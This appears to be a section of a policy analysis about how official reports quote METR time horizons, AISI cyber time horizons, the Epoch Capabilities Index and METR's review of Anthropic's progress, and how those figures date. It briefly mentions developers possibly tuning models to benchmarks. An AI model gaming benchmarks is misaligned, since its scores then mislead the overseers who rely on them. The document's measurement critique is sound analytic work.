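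These errors are consistent with Naam's finding that agents do much worse on companies' own work. Cotra underestimated how quickly agents would improve on software tests, while Naam criticises people who assume that the same horizons apply at work. An official could make both mistakes by using an old growth rate to predict test results and then assuming that agents will do as well in an office.

### Which warnings reach official reports?

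The official reports keep many of the warnings, but often put them in a different place from the numbers they qualify. Warnings can also go out of date. Bengio and colleagues cited METR's finding of a 19% slowdown in February 2026, the same month that METR published its update. The finding is a useful reminder that AI tools that do well on tests don't always save time, but it was based on tools from early 2025.

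In the table, "avoided" means that the report uses the data in a way that doesn't raise the problem.

| Warning | International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | GO-Science, June 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A horizon depends on the success rate | Weakened: the chapters give the rate, but the opening list just says "reliably" | Repeated: about 50% | Omitted from the summary figure and the chart |
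| Software results may not apply to other work | Repeated: the main projections cover software only | Weakened: the annex applies the trend to "many domains" | Partly repeated: the chart adds the ECI, a broader measure |
| Good test results don't guarantee good results at work | Repeated: the report calls reliable automation of long tasks infeasible and cites the developer trial | Repeated: METR's data don't directly measure messier work | Partly repeated: agents do worse than people on eight-hour research tasks |
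| Horizons of months are poorly defined | Weakened: one scenario has AI doing month-long tasks by 2030 | Weakened: a scenario uses "a month or longer", though not from METR's trend alone | Avoided: the panel writes "soon" and projects no task length |
| The growth rate may change | Repeated: the projections depend on current rates continuing | Repeated: progress slows, continues or accelerates | Weakened: "four to seven months" can look like one uncertain rate |
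| Compute is an input, not a measure of ability | Repeated: practical value may not rise smoothly with compute | Partly repeated: horizons may grow more slowly if compute does | Avoided: the panel uses compute to show who controls AI |

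## What happens when the quoted figures go out of date?

Official reports take months to write, while METR often posts new time horizons within weeks of the last ones. A report's figure can therefore be too low on the day the report is published. METR keeps a dated log of its measurements, so readers can compare each official figure with the longest time horizon METR had posted by that day.

| Document | Published | 50% horizon quoted | Longest METR had posted | Ratio |
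|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, First Key Update | October 2025 | Over 2 hours | 2 hours 17 minutes (GPT-5) | About 1 |
| OECD scenarios | 2026 | 2 hours 17 minutes | At least 4 hours 49 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) | At least 2.1 |
| Safety Report, second edition | February 2026 | Just over 2 hours | 5 hours 20 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) | About 2.3 |
| GO-Science scenarios | June 2026 | 12 hours | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) | At least 1.3 |
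| UN panel | July 2026 | None, only doubling times | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) | – |

The October update's figure was current when it was published. The February Safety Report gave almost the same figure four months later, although METR had posted Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon on 19 December. By 3 January, a METR researcher had discussed that result in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February, and by the end of the month the Safety Report's two-hour figure was less than a sixth of METR's latest.

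New models explain only part of February's gap. The larger task suite that METR released in January had also raised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon by 55%, to about three and a half hours, so the report's figure was out of date even for the model it probably described. This would have been easy to miss, because METR still gave GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes in an example on its page of current figures.

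Some delay between choosing a figure and publishing it is unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues stopped collecting evidence in October 2025. The Safety Report's drafts went to reviewers from dozens of countries, and figures chosen early get older with each round of comments.

The delay did little harm to the February report's argument that agents were too unreliable for long tasks. A horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes would still have meant failing half the time on tasks of that length. But the projection that AI would complete tasks of several hours by 2027, at an 80% success rate, was probably too cautious. By November 2026, the best models had horizons of about a working week, according to Faisal's press account. If that is a 50% horizon, then even an 80% horizon ten times shorter would be about four hours, so AI had probably reached the projected level before 2027.

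Readers can partly correct an old horizon if they know its date, by multiplying it by about 2^(age ÷ doubling time). GPT-5's figure was six months old in February, so a reader could have multiplied it by 1.8 (for a seven-month doubling time) or 2.6 (for 4.3 months). That gives 4.1 to 6 hours, and METR's best measurement at the time was 5 hours 20 minutes. A reader who takes an undated figure as current will project every later milestone too late, by as many months as the figure is old.

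An old growth rate is harder to correct. The February report used a doubling time of seven months, days after METR had published 4.3 months for models since 2023. Press accounts of METR's November update give 3.6 months. These doubling times imply yearly growth of 3.3-fold, 6.9-fold and tenfold, so if a department kept using seven months, its projections would fall further behind each year, even if they started from the latest horizon.

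### The correction of March 2026

METR first estimated Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 14.5 hours. On 3 March 2026, it corrected what it calls "a regularization mistake", and the estimate fell to about 12.0 hours, according to Metavert.

Regularisation is a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape when there is little data. Its strength matters most for the best models, because they fail so few tasks that the results barely show where the curve should fall.

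| Model | First figure | Revised figure | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | About 3.5 hours | New task suite, January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes | New task suite, January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 14.5 hours | About 12 hours | Correction, March 2026 |

The correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 17%, which is about five weeks of progress if horizons double every 4.3 months. Two days later, Cotra gave the model's 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that covers more than 15 months of progress at the same rate. Because the correction was small relative to this uncertainty, an official who had quoted 14.5 hours with its interval would have had little to retract.

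None of the five official reports used the uncorrected value. The second Safety Report came out before METR had measured Opus 4.6, and GO-Science used 12 hours. This was partly luck, because the higher figure was public for only 11 days. GO-Science attached its 12 hours to February 2026, when METR's website still showed about 14.5, so anyone who checks the number against a copy of the site saved that month will find a mismatch. Giving the access date as well as the model's date would prevent this.

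### The 16-hour ceiling

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". Metavert gives the model's result as at least 16 hours.

If an agent passes nearly all the longest tasks, METR can't tell where it would start to fail. Suppose that METR had ten tasks of about 16 hours each and that β, the steepness of its curve, was 1. An agent with a 30-hour horizon would pass 6.5 of them on average, and one with a 60-hour horizon would pass 7.9. One or two lucky passes could therefore double the estimate.

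A test is *saturated* when models succeed on it so often that it no longer shows how capable they are. Within weeks of releasing its new suite, METR described it as "nearly saturated" in its February progress report. In April, five weeks before METR posted its notice, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

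GO-Science had a reasonable case for using 12 hours in June, because that figure was below the ceiling and "at least 16" is only a lower limit. But readers of the scenarios could not tell that METR's tests had stopped keeping up with the models. METR had other evidence that its tests had fallen behind. In its progress report for March to June, it said that in MirrorCode, its joint benchmark with Epoch, agents could complete tasks that would take people weeks.

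METR had also not measured every leading model. In May, it had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. A public model may therefore have a longer horizon than any METR has published.

Some commentators tried to estimate time horizons above the ceiling. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted Mythos Preview's jump in the ECI into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 87 hours. That estimate was probably much too high, since METR's later tests put newer models at only about 40 hours, though on different tasks.

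METR has been able to measure longer time horizons since November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks. Most of the figures for how long people take on these tasks are estimates, so METR now has to rely more on judgement. The update includes an appendix of diagnostics for the time horizons, the kind of check that Nguyen and Fithian had recommended the month before.

Extending Opus 4.6's 12 hours to November at METR's slower and faster rates would have given 29 and 51 hours, a range that includes the newly reported working week. An official who kept quoting 12 hours would have been too low by a factor of more than three.

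### AISI's cyber time horizons

The UK government's AISI measures time horizons with its own cybersecurity tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. It mainly reports the horizon at an 80% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

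AISI's figures go out of date too. In November 2025, it estimated that AI models' time horizons on cyber tasks were doubling every eight months, and it published that estimate in December. By February 2026, it had shortened its internal estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. The faster rate became public in May. By then, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not yet tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

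AISI's task set also has a ceiling. The longest task takes a person 12 hours. Only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI can calculate a time horizon only because it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, models succeed too often. The limit makes old and new models comparable but understates what the new ones can do. In a separate test, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably have kept improving with more.

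That separate test uses *cyber ranges*, which are simulated company networks that a model attacks over many steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges, succeeding in six of ten attempts on one and three of ten on the other. An earlier version had not completed both, so an official figure can go out of date even when no new model has come out.

AISI's work is the best available check on METR's growth rate because it uses different tasks and different human completion times. AISI calculated a comparable doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results, close to the 4.7 months it found in its own. Leaving out any one model kept AISI's own figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The agreement is strong evidence that METR's choice of tasks did not create the rapid recent growth in software horizons. It is only weak evidence about other kinds of work,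 since hacking and programming require many of the same skills.

Outsiders can examine AISI's method and error ranges, but the article doesn't include task-by-task results they could reanalyse, which METR does publish. AISI's figures have official standing within government from the start because AISI is part of a department. AISI tracks the trend to help governments prepare and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses. Even so, none of the time horizons in the official reports above comes from AISI.

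Governments can also run more tests themselves. METR has released Hawk, its software for running large numbers of evaluations, and says at least one government unit uses it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI is less likely to hit a ceiling because it combines many benchmarks. Epoch gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty, then adjusts all of them together until they match the test results as closely as possible. The basic formula is another S-shaped curve:

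Expected result = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with an ECI of 150 would be expected to score 50%, one with 160 would score 73%, and one with 174, the record in November 2026, would score 92%. At that point the benchmark could measure little further progress, but a harder one could still separate the leading models. Scores from models that have taken both tests make it possible to put the two on the same scale.

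In the UN panel's chart, scores have recently risen by 15.3 points a year. At that rate, a four-month-old score is about five points too low. A point has no everyday meaning, so a minister can use the index to see that progress has sped up, but not what AI can now do.

A high score doesn't guarantee useful work, either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

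Outsiders can check the ECI fairly well because Epoch publishes its benchmark data. Old scores will probably shift slightly as new results are added, because all the scores are calculated together. The UN panel has used the index, at least in a chart, making it the only one of these alternatives known to appear in the official reports above.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public tests cannot show what unreleased models can do. To find out how fast Anthropic was improving its models, METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews. METR accepted free model use but no payment.

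The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR therefore gave a wider range, 1.3 to 3, for its overall conclusion of a doubling.

According to Mowshowitz, adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. A report that relies on public models can therefore be out of date even if it uses the newest public data.

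When METR included models from all developers, progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for Anthropic's larger speedup. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do.

The factor of 1.9 is easy to confuse with the ECI's. In the UN panel's chart, the ECI's growth rate also rose about 1.9-fold, but starting in April 2024. METR found a further speed-up after October 2025. The two figures compare different periods, so a briefing would be wrong to treat them as confirming each other.

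METR guessed that AI's own help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used this to estimate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which matches 2^0.8. Even if the 80% were exact, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up would give 1.2 to 2.4 by the same calculation. All the forecasters in the group now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

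The new forecast came out five days after METR's assessment. A government can't revise a national strategy that quickly, and it probably shouldn't do so based on one company's data and a guess about the cause.

METR's assessment is also the hardest of these measures to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to keep it from competitors. Readers can see which kinds of evidence are missing, including internal estimates of progress in algorithms, but not what that evidence showed. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

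Company reports can also be out of date. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of automating its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A regulator relying on the August report would have had to wait until November for METR's assessment.

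The assessment appeared after all five official reports, so none of them could have used it. Mowshowitz argued that Congress should read the full version and supported a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for what it knows. Lawmakers could then judge evidence that METR has seen but the public has not.
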